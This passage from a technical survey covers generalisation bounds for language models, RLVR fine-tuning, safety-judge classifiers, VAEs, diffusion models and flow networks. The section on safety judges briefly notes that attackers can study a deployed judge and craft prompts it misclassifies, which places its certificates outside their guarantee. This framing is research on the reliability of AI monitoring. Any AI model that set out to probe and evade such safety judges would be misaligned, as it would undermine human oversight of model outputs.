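In the original proof, independence made the average of a product of n factors equal to the product of their averages. Tokens are dependent, so we instead bound the factors exp(λZᵢ/n) one at a time, starting from the last. Once every token but the last is known, all the earlier factors are fixed. If the loss has range Δ, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average of the last factor by exp(λ²Δ²/8n²). We replace the factor with this bound, move back one token and repeat. After n steps, the average of the whole product is at most exp(λ²Δ²/8n), the same bound as for independent examples.

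This result is Azuma's inequality. Markov's inequality and a union bound over models then give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model h at once,

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎] ≤ r(h) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The published theorem also allows Δ to vary between tokens, to fit the token-by-token mixing described earlier. The proof does not quite cover this case, because it uses Azuma's inequality, which requires ranges known in advance. Fixing a short list of values for λ beforehand and dividing δ among them would repair the proof and loosen the bound only negligibly.

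The larger budget allows milder compression. The first two rows below show models trained in compressed form, and the first row uses the chunk-level bound. *Monarch matrices* are products of two block-diagonal matrices. The other rows show previously released models, compressed only by storing each weight with fewer bits. The LLaMA2 models, released by Meta in 2023, use 2 bits per weight, and their bounds use Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

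| Model | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing | Bound on first-choice error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M weights, SubLoRA, chunks | 12.09 | 15.62 | 96.2% |
| GPT-2, 124M weights, Monarch | 7.65 | 15.62 | 75.9% |
| GPT-2, 124M weights, as released | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774M weights, as released | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7B weights | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13B weights | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
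| LLaMA2, 70B weights | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

These were the first certificates for language models that write good text. The LLaMA2 bounds hold even though the researchers did not know what text Meta trained on, because the description covers every weight and the code does not depend on the Amber dataset.

Within each family, the larger model has the worse bound. At 2 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model has a description of about 14 billion bits, which gives a square-root term of 0.064. For the 70-billion-weight model, the term is 0.20. With a loss range of about 18 bits, the penalties are roughly 1.1 and 3.6 bits. The difference between the penalties is larger than the gap between the two bounds, so the larger model predicts better, and its bound is worse only because its description is longer.

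A bound of 7.6 bits could reflect only word frequencies and common phrases. To test this, the researchers trained versions of GPT-2 limited to the last few tokens and compared them with tables of token counts (*Markov chains*). The best bound for any table was 10.5 bits, with one token of context. GPT-2's bound was 9.0 bits with two tokens of context, 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. The bound therefore reflects more than token counts, but nearly all of the certified improvement comes from the last four tokens.

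### What a token-level bound leaves out

The token-level bound limits the average loss over contexts in the training text if the next token were drawn again at each one. It does not cover contexts from new documents.

Suppose every context in the training text completely determined its next token. A lookup table of the text would then have zero token-level risk but could predict nothing in a new document. The token-level bound would not certify this table, because the table's description would be about as long as the text. Even so, the theorem does not show that a low token-level risk carries over to new documents, whereas the document-level bound covers them directly.

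*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* gives two reasons to think that the bound measures more than memorization. The first is a good one. The next token is often very uncertain, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well by repeating its training data. The second is weaker. Across four sizes of GPT-2, an estimate of the bounded quantity has a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks, but almost any measure of quality that improves with size would correlate strongly across so few models.

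The restriction to known contexts matters little in some applications. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from an existing amino acid sequence and change a few positions. For models trained on antibody sequences, the token-level bounds were between 1.62 and 2.41 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

### Bounds that improve with scale

Developers usually train larger models on more text. For a fixed computing budget, about 20 training tokens per weight gives the best results. At that ratio and 4 bits per weight, the description length is 0.2 bits per token, so the square-root term is the same for models of any size. Finzi and co-authors set out to explain why larger models nevertheless generalise well.

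Their 2025 paper, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bounds the same token-level risk with a sharper inequality. Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, which is large because of rare, badly predicted tokens. The new inequality also uses how much the losses vary. It measures each loss against the average loss that would result if the next token were drawn from the model's own predicted distribution. This average can be calculated before seeing the token, whereas the true expected loss depends on the unknown source of the text.

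Let c be the description length per token in natural units (plus a negligible term for δ), V the number of possible tokens, and σ the measured variation of the loss. For a compressed model q made from an original model h, the bound is

R(q) ≤ r(h) + c ln V + σ√c + √(2c) + (r(q) − r(h)).

The last term is the loss in accuracy from compression, and √(2c) comes from mixing with uniform guesses. The leading term is now proportional to c instead of √c. With 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, c is 0.139. The old leading term, ln V × √(c/2), would be about 2.9 nats, and the new one is 1.5 nats. (A nat is 1.44 bits.)

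The experiments used the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion weights, with their weights rounded to 4 bits. The largest model did not compress properly, so the results leave it out. The bounds improved with size, but c ln V and √(2c) add up to about 2.0 nats for every model. According to the published fit for σ, the variation term falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to 0.12 at 7 billion. The compression loss also shrinks by a fraction of a nat. Most of the guaranteed gap therefore does not change with scale in these experiments, and much of the improvement in the bound comes from the falling training loss.

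There is a second reason to think the gap should eventually vanish. If a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models, the sender can encode each token using the current model, and both can then train on it. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model, and the total message length is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the length of the text encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so information per token falls as models grow.

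This estimate does not give a certificate. Bounding the model's information from above requires subtracting a lower bound on the information the text contains beyond the model, but encoding the text with the final model gives an upper bound. The paper acknowledges that its value is not a strict lower bound. Even if the estimate were valid, it would be smaller than a count of 4 bits per weight only for models with more than roughly 20 billion weights.

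### Fine-tuning with checkable rewards

A model can predict the next token well and still give wrong answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The program might compare a final number with the known solution or run code on tests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights trained this way.

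The bounds apply to the average reward on new problems from the same source as the training problems. Two kinds of chance affect this reward. The training problems are a random sample, and the model draws its answers at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The second kind complicates the usual proof because each model has a different distribution of answers and the number of possible answers is extremely large.

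The *Gumbel-max trick* separates the randomness from the model. For each possible token v, it draws a number ξᵥ = −ln(−ln U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. It then chooses the token with the largest value of ln pᵥ + ξᵥ, where pᵥ is the probability the model gives token v.

This rule picks each token v with probability exactly pᵥ. The quantity exp(−ξᵥ) = −ln U is exponentially distributed, like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. Choosing the largest ln pᵥ + ξᵥ is the same as choosing the smallest exp(−ξᵥ)/pᵥ, which is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens pᵥ times per minute on average. The chance that a given event comes first is proportional to its rate, pᵥ.

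For example, suppose three tokens have noise values 0.1, 1.8 and 0.5. If a model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.26, 0.19 and −1.80, so the model outputs the second token. With the same noise, a model with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 outputs the first. The whole answer is therefore a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model. The noise has the same distribution for all models, so a union bound can cover them all at once.

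Suppose there are n problems, s sampled answers per problem, a reward with range Δ, and a model whose changes from the base model take k bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model at once,

true average reward ≥ measured average reward − Δ (1 + 1/√s) √( (k ln 2 + 2 ln k + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, with δ/2 each time. One application compares the model's exact success rates on the n problems with its average success rate on all problems. The other compares those exact rates with the rates measured from s answers, and gives the 1/√s. The term 2 ln k accounts for encoding the length of the description.

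With 100 bits, 10,000 problems, 16 answers to each, a reward between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 9.2 + 3.7 = 82.2, the square root is √(82.2/20,000) = 0.064, and the factor in front is 1.25. The penalty is therefore 0.080, so a measured accuracy of 70% certifies a true accuracy of at least 62%.

Sampling new answers for the measurement after training is finished would reduce the penalty for sampling. The noise in those answers is independent of the chosen model, so that part of the proof needs no union bound. In the example, the sampling penalty then falls from 0.016 to 0.003, and the total from 0.080 to about 0.068.

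### Training a model that fits in a kilobyte

The base model is Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. It counts as part of the fixed decoder, so only the changes made by fine-tuning add to the description length. (This requires that the base model has not already learned from the same problems, an issue for a later section.)

Zhu and colleagues first train a "teacher" with reinforcement learning and ordinary LoRA of rank 64. The teacher can be as complex as they like because the bound depends only on the final model. They then train a much smaller "student" by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. This provides far more feedback than a single reward at the end of each answer.

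The student uses *TinyLoRA*, which takes the strongest directions of each frozen weight matrix, combines them with fixed random matrices, and trains only a few multipliers. The student has 16 multipliers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total. The last step rounds each multiplier to one of five shared values and compresses the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, at most one kilobyte.

The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training TinyLoRA directly with rewards, without distillation, lowered the certified accuracy by 15% on average. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same base model gave vacuous bounds.

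The certified accuracies are 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the student's. The last column below comes from putting the published settings into the bound and includes 2.2 points for measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the problems.

| Domain | Problems | Description length | Measured minus certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
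| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL (database queries) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

Text-to-SQL has the longest description but the smallest gap, because it has over five times as many problems as any other domain. Its gain over the base model is also very large. In a separate calculation using the training reward, which is −1 for malformed answers, Zhu and colleagues report a certified value of 0.56 and a measured value of 0.64, compared with 0.04 for the base model. Some of this gain may come from learning the required answer format. The certified value also looks slightly too high, because the penalty for a reward with a range of 2 should be about 0.12 instead of 0.08.

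These are useful certificates for a capable model, but the simpler method of testing on held-out problems would have given better ones. Each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps with 64 problems per step, so together they used at most 25,600 problems. In every domain, a given training run left more than 90% of the problems unused. Testing the student on 4,096 of those would give a bound within about two percentage points of its measured accuracy. This bound would not require compression, so it could also certify the teacher, which is more accurate.

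### Judges that classify outputs as safe or unsafe

Companies increasingly use language models to check the outputs of other language models. A safety judge takes a prompt and a response and classifies the response as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues certified such judges in a setting where labelled examples are often scarce.

A judge's risk depends on what it judges. The bounds assume a fixed *generator*, meaning the model or models that write the responses. The generator's weights, system prompt (standing instructions) and method of sampling tokens must all stay the same. Each example consists of a prompt drawn from a fixed source, the generator's response and a human label. The risk is the judge's average loss on new prompt–response pairs produced in the same way. The pairs may contain attempts to trick the generator, as long as the same mixture of attempts appears after deployment.

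The judges start from five existing safety models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Fine-tuning adapts them to each benchmark's safety rules. The smallest adapters use TinyLoRA and have a single trainable number per layer, shared by all the matrices in that layer.

Rounding to 2 bits stores each number as −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. At this size, the scales can take up most of the description. For a model with 32 layers, the numbers take 64 bits, and a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds another 512. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for all layers in a version they call LoRA-GT, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

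With only 792 examples, for a judge with a 15% training error, reducing the code from 576 bits to 80 lowers the binary-kl certificate from about 64% to about 32%, ignoring a few bits for the random seed and the length of the code.

A single scale has to suit every layer. Choosing the smallest scale that can represent the largest number without cutting it off works badly, because it rounds every number less than a third as large to zero. Searching over smaller scales reduced the average increase in training error caused by 2-bit rounding from 12.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

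The table gives the range over the five judges with LoRA-GT adapters. The certificates hold with probability 95%.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Error: certificate | Error: test | Brier risk: certificate | Brier risk: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 0.307–0.337 | 0.118–0.141 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 0.217–0.267 | 0.104–0.142 |
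| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 0.142–0.224 | 0.118–0.182 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 0.129–0.160 | 0.122–0.147 |

LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. The size of the underlying model mattered less than the length of the adapter's description. On BeaverTails, the certificates were within two points of the test errors.

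Lamb and colleagues describe all of these certificates as non-vacuous, which is too generous for the Brier risk on Egida, the smallest benchmark. A judge that always forecasts a 50% chance of "unsafe" has a Brier risk of 0.25 on any data. All five Brier certificates on Egida are above 0.25, and so is one on OpenAI Moderation. The error certificates are all well below the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

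The short descriptions also made the judges less accurate. Ordinary LoRA adapters had vacuous bounds in every case, but their test errors on Egida were between 8.7% and 11.2%. The certified judges' error rates were 3 to 9 percentage points higher, in some cases nearly double. On BeaverTails the difference was 2 to 7 points.

### Comparison with held-out bounds for judges

The main attraction of these certificates is that the judge can train on every labelled example. Lamb and colleagues compared them with held-out bounds, setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the examples to compute the latter. When they set aside very few, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates when about 10% of the examples were set aside on those two benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails,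 the two were always within three percentage points.

So even with 792 examples, holding out about 80 is enough to match the PAC-Bayes certificate. A held-out bound also doesn't depend on description length, so it can certify an ordinary LoRA adapter. If such an adapter made errors on 10% of 79 held-out examples, the bound would be about 20%, far below the 36% to 40% in the table. Training on a tenth fewer examples would have to raise the error rate a lot to cancel that advantage.

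Lamb and colleagues reply, as defenders of learned priors do, that a held-out bound does not explain why a model generalises, because a thousand-bit adapter and a million-bit adapter with the same held-out error get the same bound. But someone deciding whether to rely on a judge mainly needs to know its error rate.

### When the generator or the prompts change

A certificate for a judge stops holding if the generator gets new weights, a new system prompt or different sampling settings, or if users start sending different prompts. The judge may still work well, but the theorem no longer bounds its error.

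The benchmarks show how narrow the guarantee is. The BeaverTails responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, so even the tightest certificates in the table do not cover the outputs of any current system. The Egida responses come from ten open models, and the guarantee covers only their mixture. If each model wrote a tenth of the responses, misjudging every response from one model would add only 10 percentage points to a judge's overall error. OpenAI Moderation contains prompts without responses, so its certificates do not depend on any generator.

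If the distribution of prompt–response pairs shifts by a total variation distance of 0.05, the judge's error rate can rise by at most five percentage points, but nobody has a reliable way to measure this distance for text. Attackers are a harder case because they can study a deployed judge and send the prompts on which it fails. The sample used for certification may include attacks, but not ones that people invent in response to this judge.

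The remedy is to test the judge again on newly labelled data. Because the judge is already fixed, the new bound needs no penalty for description length. If the judge errs on 15% of 1,000 new pairs, the held-out bound on its error rate is 18%, which is tighter than most of the original certificates.

Zhu and colleagues used the same approach to certify each of their four fine-tuned students on labelled problems from the three domains it was not trained on. Nine of the twelve certificates were above the base model's measured accuracy. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a certified accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The one trained on database queries did worst on mathematics, where its certificate was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy.

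## Generative models and learned samplers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so we can calculate its log loss on real text. Many image generators turn random numbers into pictures and output only the pictures, not their probabilities. A guarantee for such a model instead has to bound how far the distribution of generated pictures is from the distribution that the training pictures came from.

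Researchers mostly measure this in two ways. The total variation distance, used earlier as a loss, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the real data always equal 0 and a model always generates 0.01, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01.

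Neither distance is an average of losses on single examples, so the earlier theorems don't apply directly. *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) adapts the theory to variational autoencoders, a family of image generators. The same researchers had adapted it to adversarial models earlier that year.

### Adversarial models

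A *generative adversarial network* consists of a generator, which turns random noise into samples, and a critic, which is trained to distinguish those samples from real data. In the Wasserstein version, the critic is a function whose outputs on any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. The Wasserstein distance is the largest gap any such function can have between its average on real data and its average on generated data, so a well-trained critic estimates this distance.

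The PAC-Bayes analysis puts a prior P and a posterior Q over the generator's weights, as with stochastic neural networks, and bounds the average Wasserstein distance under Q. In simplified form, the proof works as follows. For a fixed generator g, let W(g) be its distance from the true source and Ŵ(g) its distance from the n training examples. The average of Ŵ(g) over samples is at least W(g), because the best critic can exploit chance features of a sample. If all data lie in a region of diameter Δ, replacing one example changes Ŵ(g) by at most Δ/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions with this property, then bounds the exponential moment of the gap. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

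W(Q) ≤ Ŵ(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λΔ²/8n.

In high dimensions, the first term can be large even for a perfect generator, because a finite sample is far from its source distribution. For data that fill d dimensions, this distance shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions halving it takes about 1,000 times as many examples. A generator that merely repeats the training examples has Ŵ = 0, so only the KL term penalises it. Restricting the critics to a certain class of networks lowers the first term, but the guarantee then covers only differences that those critics can detect. The experiments gave non-vacuous bounds for Wasserstein networks on synthetic data.

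### Variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* has two networks. The encoder maps an image x to a Gaussian distribution Q(z|x) over short lists of numbers z, called codes, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training minimises the average reconstruction error plus the average KL divergence from Q(z|x) to a standard Gaussian P. The decoder generates a new image from a code drawn from P.

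Mbacke and colleagues use these distributions as the prior and posterior of a PAC-Bayes bound. The models in the bound are therefore codes, not network weights, and each image has its own posterior. This requires no extra randomness, and training already reduces the KL divergence in the bound.

They bound three quantities: the reconstruction error on new images, the distance from the source to images decoded from the training images' codes, and the distance from the source to newly generated images. Let r be the average reconstruction error and κ the average KL divergence per image. The bound on the second quantity is

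r + (nκ + ln(1/δ))/λ + λΔ²/8n.

The other two bounds add terms that depend on how smooth the networks are. A network's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The bound for new images adds the decoder's constant times the average distance between the codes' distributions and P. The reconstruction bound adds the encoder's constant times the decoder's constant times the average distance between a new image and a training image.

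These bounds do not tighten in the usual way as n grows. Mbacke and colleagues suggest that λ ≈ √n gives a rate of 1/√n, but the KL term is then κ√n, which grows unless the codes carry less and less information about the images. With the best choice, λ = n√(8κ)/Δ, the last two terms add up to about Δ√(κ/2) for any n. Since no two images are more than Δ apart, the bound is vacuous once κ reaches 2 nats. A single code coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 already adds 2.3 nats, so any encoder that describes images in detail will exceed 2 nats.

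The reconstruction bound is also loose if the autoencoder reproduces two different images exactly. The encoder and decoder together then preserve the distance between those images, so the product of their Lipschitz constants is at least 1. The added term is therefore at least the average distance between a new image and a training image, which is the average error of ignoring the input and returning a random training image.

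The theorems also hold for every encoder but only for a decoder fixed in advance. Because training adjusts the two networks together, the certificate has to be computed on images that neither network trained on. With 10,000 such images, an ordinary held-out bound on the reconstruction error adds only 1.2% of Δ to the measured error at δ = 0.05 and requires no smoothness assumption. The paper's experiments are preliminary and use synthetic data.

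### Accounting for a learned decoder

Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, object that a bound for a fixed decoder ignores how well the decoder generalises. They instead give an information-theoretic bound rather than a PAC-Bayesian one, and it bounds the distance only on average over possible training sets.

Let KLᵢ be the divergence from the prior to image i's code distribution. Let Iᵢ be the *mutual information* between training image i and its reconstruction once the code is known, which measures how much the reconstruction reveals about the image beyond what the code contains. If the reconstruction error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, the average Wasserstein distance from the source to newly generated images is at most the average reconstruction error plus

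(s√2/n) Σᵢ √(E[KLᵢ] + Iᵢ).

The two terms under the root describe two ways to overfit. If the codes contain nothing about the images, KLᵢ is zero and any overfitting comes from the decoder. If each code fully determines its image, Iᵢ is zero and any overfitting comes from the encoder.

This bound does not require a fixed decoder or the extra Lipschitz term. But for data of diameter Δ, we can take s = Δ/2, and if every image has a divergence of κ, the encoder's part alone is again Δ√(κ/2), so the bound again becomes vacuous at κ = 2 nats. Computing Iᵢ exactly would also require knowing how the decoder varies over all possible training sets.

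### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* learns from images to which noise is gradually added until, after a diffusion time T, they are almost pure noise. A network learns to reverse this process by estimating the *score*, the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. It then uses the score to turn pure noise into an image step by step.

Chen and colleagues treat the noising process as an encoder and the reverse process as a decoder. The noising process isn't learned, so its KL divergence from pure noise has an exact formula, and it goes to zero as the diffusion time T grows. A longer diffusion time is not always better, though, because the upper bound on the decoder's mutual information term is proportional to T/n for a fixed level of noise. A longer reverse process gives the training images more opportunity to influence the output.

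The experiments mostly support this. On a two-dimensional spiral with 200 training points, the estimated bound and the KL divergence measured on test points were lowest at intermediate diffusion times T, and the best samples came from T between 0.4 and 0.6. For models trained on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets, the bound and the test log-likelihood both showed a trade-off. With only 16 training images, the bound was lowest at about T = 0.8, but the test measurements showed no trade-off, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating a KL divergence in high dimensions.

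They reasonably recommend using the bound to choose T, but it is not a certificate, because it holds only on average and contains an unknown sub-Gaussian parameter. The limit on the decoder's term also assumes that the score of the noised training set is bounded everywhere, but that set is a mixture of Gaussians, whose score grows without limit far from the training images. A KL divergence has no maximum, so any finite bound on it would qualify as non-vacuous, the term they use for theirs.

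Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, give a bound that holds with high probability. They start from an existing result that limits the KL divergence from the data to the generated images by three errors: starting from pure noise instead of fully noised images, using a finite step size, and using a network's estimate of the score. They then split the score error into three parts:

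- the difference between the network's score and the exact score of the noised training set,
- the generalisation gap of the loss used in training, which measures how well the network removes noise,
- a difference between the training set and the source that doesn't depend on the network.

A network that makes the first part zero would reproduce the training images, so low training error alone does not indicate success. The second part is an ordinary generalisation gap, because the denoising loss is an average over examples. Bounds developed for classifiers can therefore apply to diffusion models.

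For one training method, Dupuis and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound from 2018. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step, so training produces a distribution over final weights, which serves as Q. The prior comes from a similar noisy process that does not use the data. If a step has size η, gradient g and noise variance 2η/β, then the gradient moves the mean by ηg, and the step adds

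η²‖g‖² / (2 × 2η/β) = βη‖g‖²/4

to the KL divergence. A training run with small gradients therefore has a small penalty.

On a four-dimensional mixture of nine Gaussians, the gradient quantity from this bound was larger than the measured gap but correlated well with it. The theorem doesn't cover Adam, the optimiser most people use, because Adam adds no noise. A similar quantity still correlated well with the gap when models were trained with Adam on photographs of butterflies and flowers. So did measures of the shape of the training path, such as the total length of the shortest tree connecting the successive weights. The correlations were less consistent on MNIST.

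The term that depends only on the data shrinks like 1/√n for a fixed step size, but its constant can be very large. If the data lie within a distance D of the origin and the step size is h, the available upper bounds on a squared distance in this term contain the factor exp(2D²/(e^h − 1)), which is about 10⁸⁶ when D = 1 and h = 0.01. Neither 2025 analysis gives a usable certificate for an image generator, and the 2023 PAC-Bayes bounds have not produced one for real images.

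### Flow networks and a bounded risk

Samplers whose target is partly known are easier to certify. A *generative flow network* builds an object step by step, for example a DNA string one letter at a time or a causal graph one edge at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to a reward R(x). The reward of any object can be calculated or measured, but the sum of all rewards, which is needed to convert them into probabilities, is usually unknown.

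A complete sequence of steps is called a *trajectory*. The usual training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the probability the network assigns to a trajectory and the probability that trajectory should have. This loss has no upper limit, so da Silva and colleagues certify a different risk that lies between 0 and 1. To define this risk, they draw B objects from a sampling policy, rescale the network's probabilities for those objects to sum to 1, do the same for the objects' rewards, and take the total variation distance between the two lists. The risk is the average of this distance over such draws.

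Suppose B = 2, the rewards are 3 and 1, and the network gives each object a probability of 0.002. Rescaled to sum to 1, the rewards become (0.75, 0.25) and the probabilities become (0.5, 0.5), so the distance is 0.25. The calculation doesn't require the sum of all rewards.

To get certificates, da Silva and colleagues drew 30,000 trajectories and trained the centre of a Gaussian prior on 60% of them. They then trained the posterior on all 30,000, using the unbounded loss as a substitute for the risk, and computed the bound on the 12,000 trajectories not used to train the prior. The four tasks were generating sets, bags (sets that allow repeats), sequences, and eight-letter DNA strings (SIX6), whose rewards are based on laboratory measurements of how strongly a human protein binds to them. All four certificates were below 1, and da Silva and colleagues describe the bounds as remarkably tight.

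A value below 1 is a weak standard here, because with B = 2, even a sampler that ignores the reward and gives every object the same probability has a risk of at most 0.5. The published formula also counts each of the 12,000 trajectories as a separate loss, although each loss involves B of them. The standard proof supports only 12,000/B independent losses, which would increase the square-root penalty by a factor of about √B. A bound is unnecessary for SIX6, which has only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible strings. One can compute the network's probability for every string and compare the whole distribution with the target.

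### A sampler that sees 90% of the objects and still fails

da Silva and colleagues also show that covering most of the possible objects isn't enough. The task is to choose 6 of 64 items, where each item has a utility and the reward of a set grows exponentially with the sum of its utilities. During training, the sampling policy never chooses item 1. The fraction of sets without that item is 58/64, so the policy can reach 90.6% of all sets. But no training example contains any information about the utility of item 1, and the network can't work out how often to include it.

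In the experiment, a network trained this way did not learn the target distribution, but one whose sampling policy mixed its own choices with random ones did. The result was the same with 32 items, where the restricted policy could reach 81.3% of the sets.

Measuring the certified risk with the same restricted policy would not reveal this failure. The risk rescales probabilities within each group of drawn objects, so it measures only whether the network's relative probabilities for those objects are correct. A network could put 99% of its total probability on sets containing item 1 and still have zero risk if its probabilities for all the other sets were proportional to their rewards.

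Their analysis measures the problem with χ², which is larger the further the sampling policy is from choosing all objects equally often, and is large when the policy rarely visits some objects. The total variation distance over all objects is at most of order √((1 + χ²) × training risk). For the restricted policy, which almost never chooses item 1, χ² was 456 with 64 items and 1,200 with 32. For the policy with random exploration, it was below 1.4 in both cases. With 64 items and the same training risk, χ² multiplies the bound by about 21 for the restricted policy and about 1.5 for the exploring policy.

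Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) ran a milder test in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, hiding randomly chosen cells of a two-dimensional grid during training and measuring how well the network filled them in. The test is milder because randomly hidden cells have visible neighbours with similar rewards, whereas hiding every set that contains item 1 removes all evidence about that item. The fraction of objects seen in training is therefore a poor predictor of how well the network will generalise.

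### Long trajectories and peaked targets

Two further theorems by da Silva and colleagues describe what makes a flow network hard to certify. Both are *oracle bounds*, which contain quantities that normally can't be computed, so they don't provide certificates.

The first bounds the KL divergence from the target distribution to the network's. As with language models, mixing in a uniform distribution keeps the log loss bounded. If every step has at most c options and a share α of each choice is uniform, a trajectory of t steps has a log loss of at most t ln(c/α). The theorem's penalty is proportional to

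t ln(c/α) − H,

where H is the entropy of the target distribution over trajectories.

For the task of choosing 16 of 32 items with α = 0.01, the first term is 16 × ln(3,200) ≈ 129 nats. If all sets have equal rewards and all orders of choosing the items are equally likely, H is about 51 and the factor is 78. If nearly all the reward belongs to one set, H falls to about 31 and the factor rises to 98. A peaked target therefore loosens the bound, though in this example the length of the trajectory matters more. A peaked target can also require a smaller α, because the mixed network must still be able to give some choices a very low probability. Finding a suitable α requires knowing the smallest reward of any object, which can be very hard to compute. The theorem also assumes that training trajectories come from the target distribution, which the network is supposed to learn.

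The second theorem treats single steps as data, much as the token-level bounds for language models do, but the benefit is limited because the penalty still depends on the number of trajectories, n. If the loss on one step is at most U, the theorem multiplies the KL divergence between posterior and prior by at least 2U/n. For a fixed total number of steps, doubling the length of the trajectories halves n and so doubles this part of the penalty.

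da Silva and colleagues respond by dividing the construction process into shorter parts, training a separate network on each, and using another network to choose among them. The total variation distance from the target fell from 0.092 to 0.072 for sets and from 0.126 to 0.094 for sequences.

### The independence assumption

The certificates require independent trajectories from a fixed distribution. In ordinary training, the sampling policy changes as the network learns, so later trajectories depend on earlier ones. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their setting to a single round of ordinary training. Krichel and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic but also use it for a classical bound based on Rademacher complexity.

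They then prove a result without it. Let ℓ be the network's expected loss on trajectories that it generates itself, and suppose that no loss exceeds M and that the sum of all rewards is known. The expected loss on trajectories from the correct distribution is then at most

ℓ + (M/√2) ℓ^(1/4).

The fourth root makes this bound loose. With M = 10 and a loss of 0.0001, the bound is still 0.71. It also uses the expected loss ℓ rather than an average over training trajectories, so it gives no certificate without a further bound on ℓ.

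A simpler solution is to draw new independent trajectories from a fixed policy after training and use them to compute a held-out bound on the risk. This is easy when a computer can calculate the rewards, but expensive when each reward requires a laboratory measurement. The policy used for the test must still reach every kind of object, or the test will miss the same failure as in the example with item 1.

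## Learning causal graphs

A causal graph records which variables directly affect which others. If homework affects exam marks, the graph has an arrow from homework to exam marks. Most learning methods look for a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG), in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Some learners return a single DAG and others return a distribution over DAGs. PAC-Bayes bounds can give an upper limit on such a learner's prediction error, but a graph can predict well even if its arrows point the wrong way.

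### Why different graphs fit the same data

Each variable in a DAG has a *structural equation*, which gives its value as a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and random noise. Let X be a student's homework grade and Y the exam mark, both measured from their averages. Suppose X is Gaussian with variance 1 and

Y = X + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1.

The exam mark then has variance 2. We can reverse the arrow by letting Y be Gaussian with variance 2 and X = Y/2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1/2. These equations give exactly the same joint distribution of grades and marks, so we can't tell the two graphs apart however many student records we collect. But if a teacher raises every homework grade by 1, exam marks rise by 1 under the first graph and don't change under the second.

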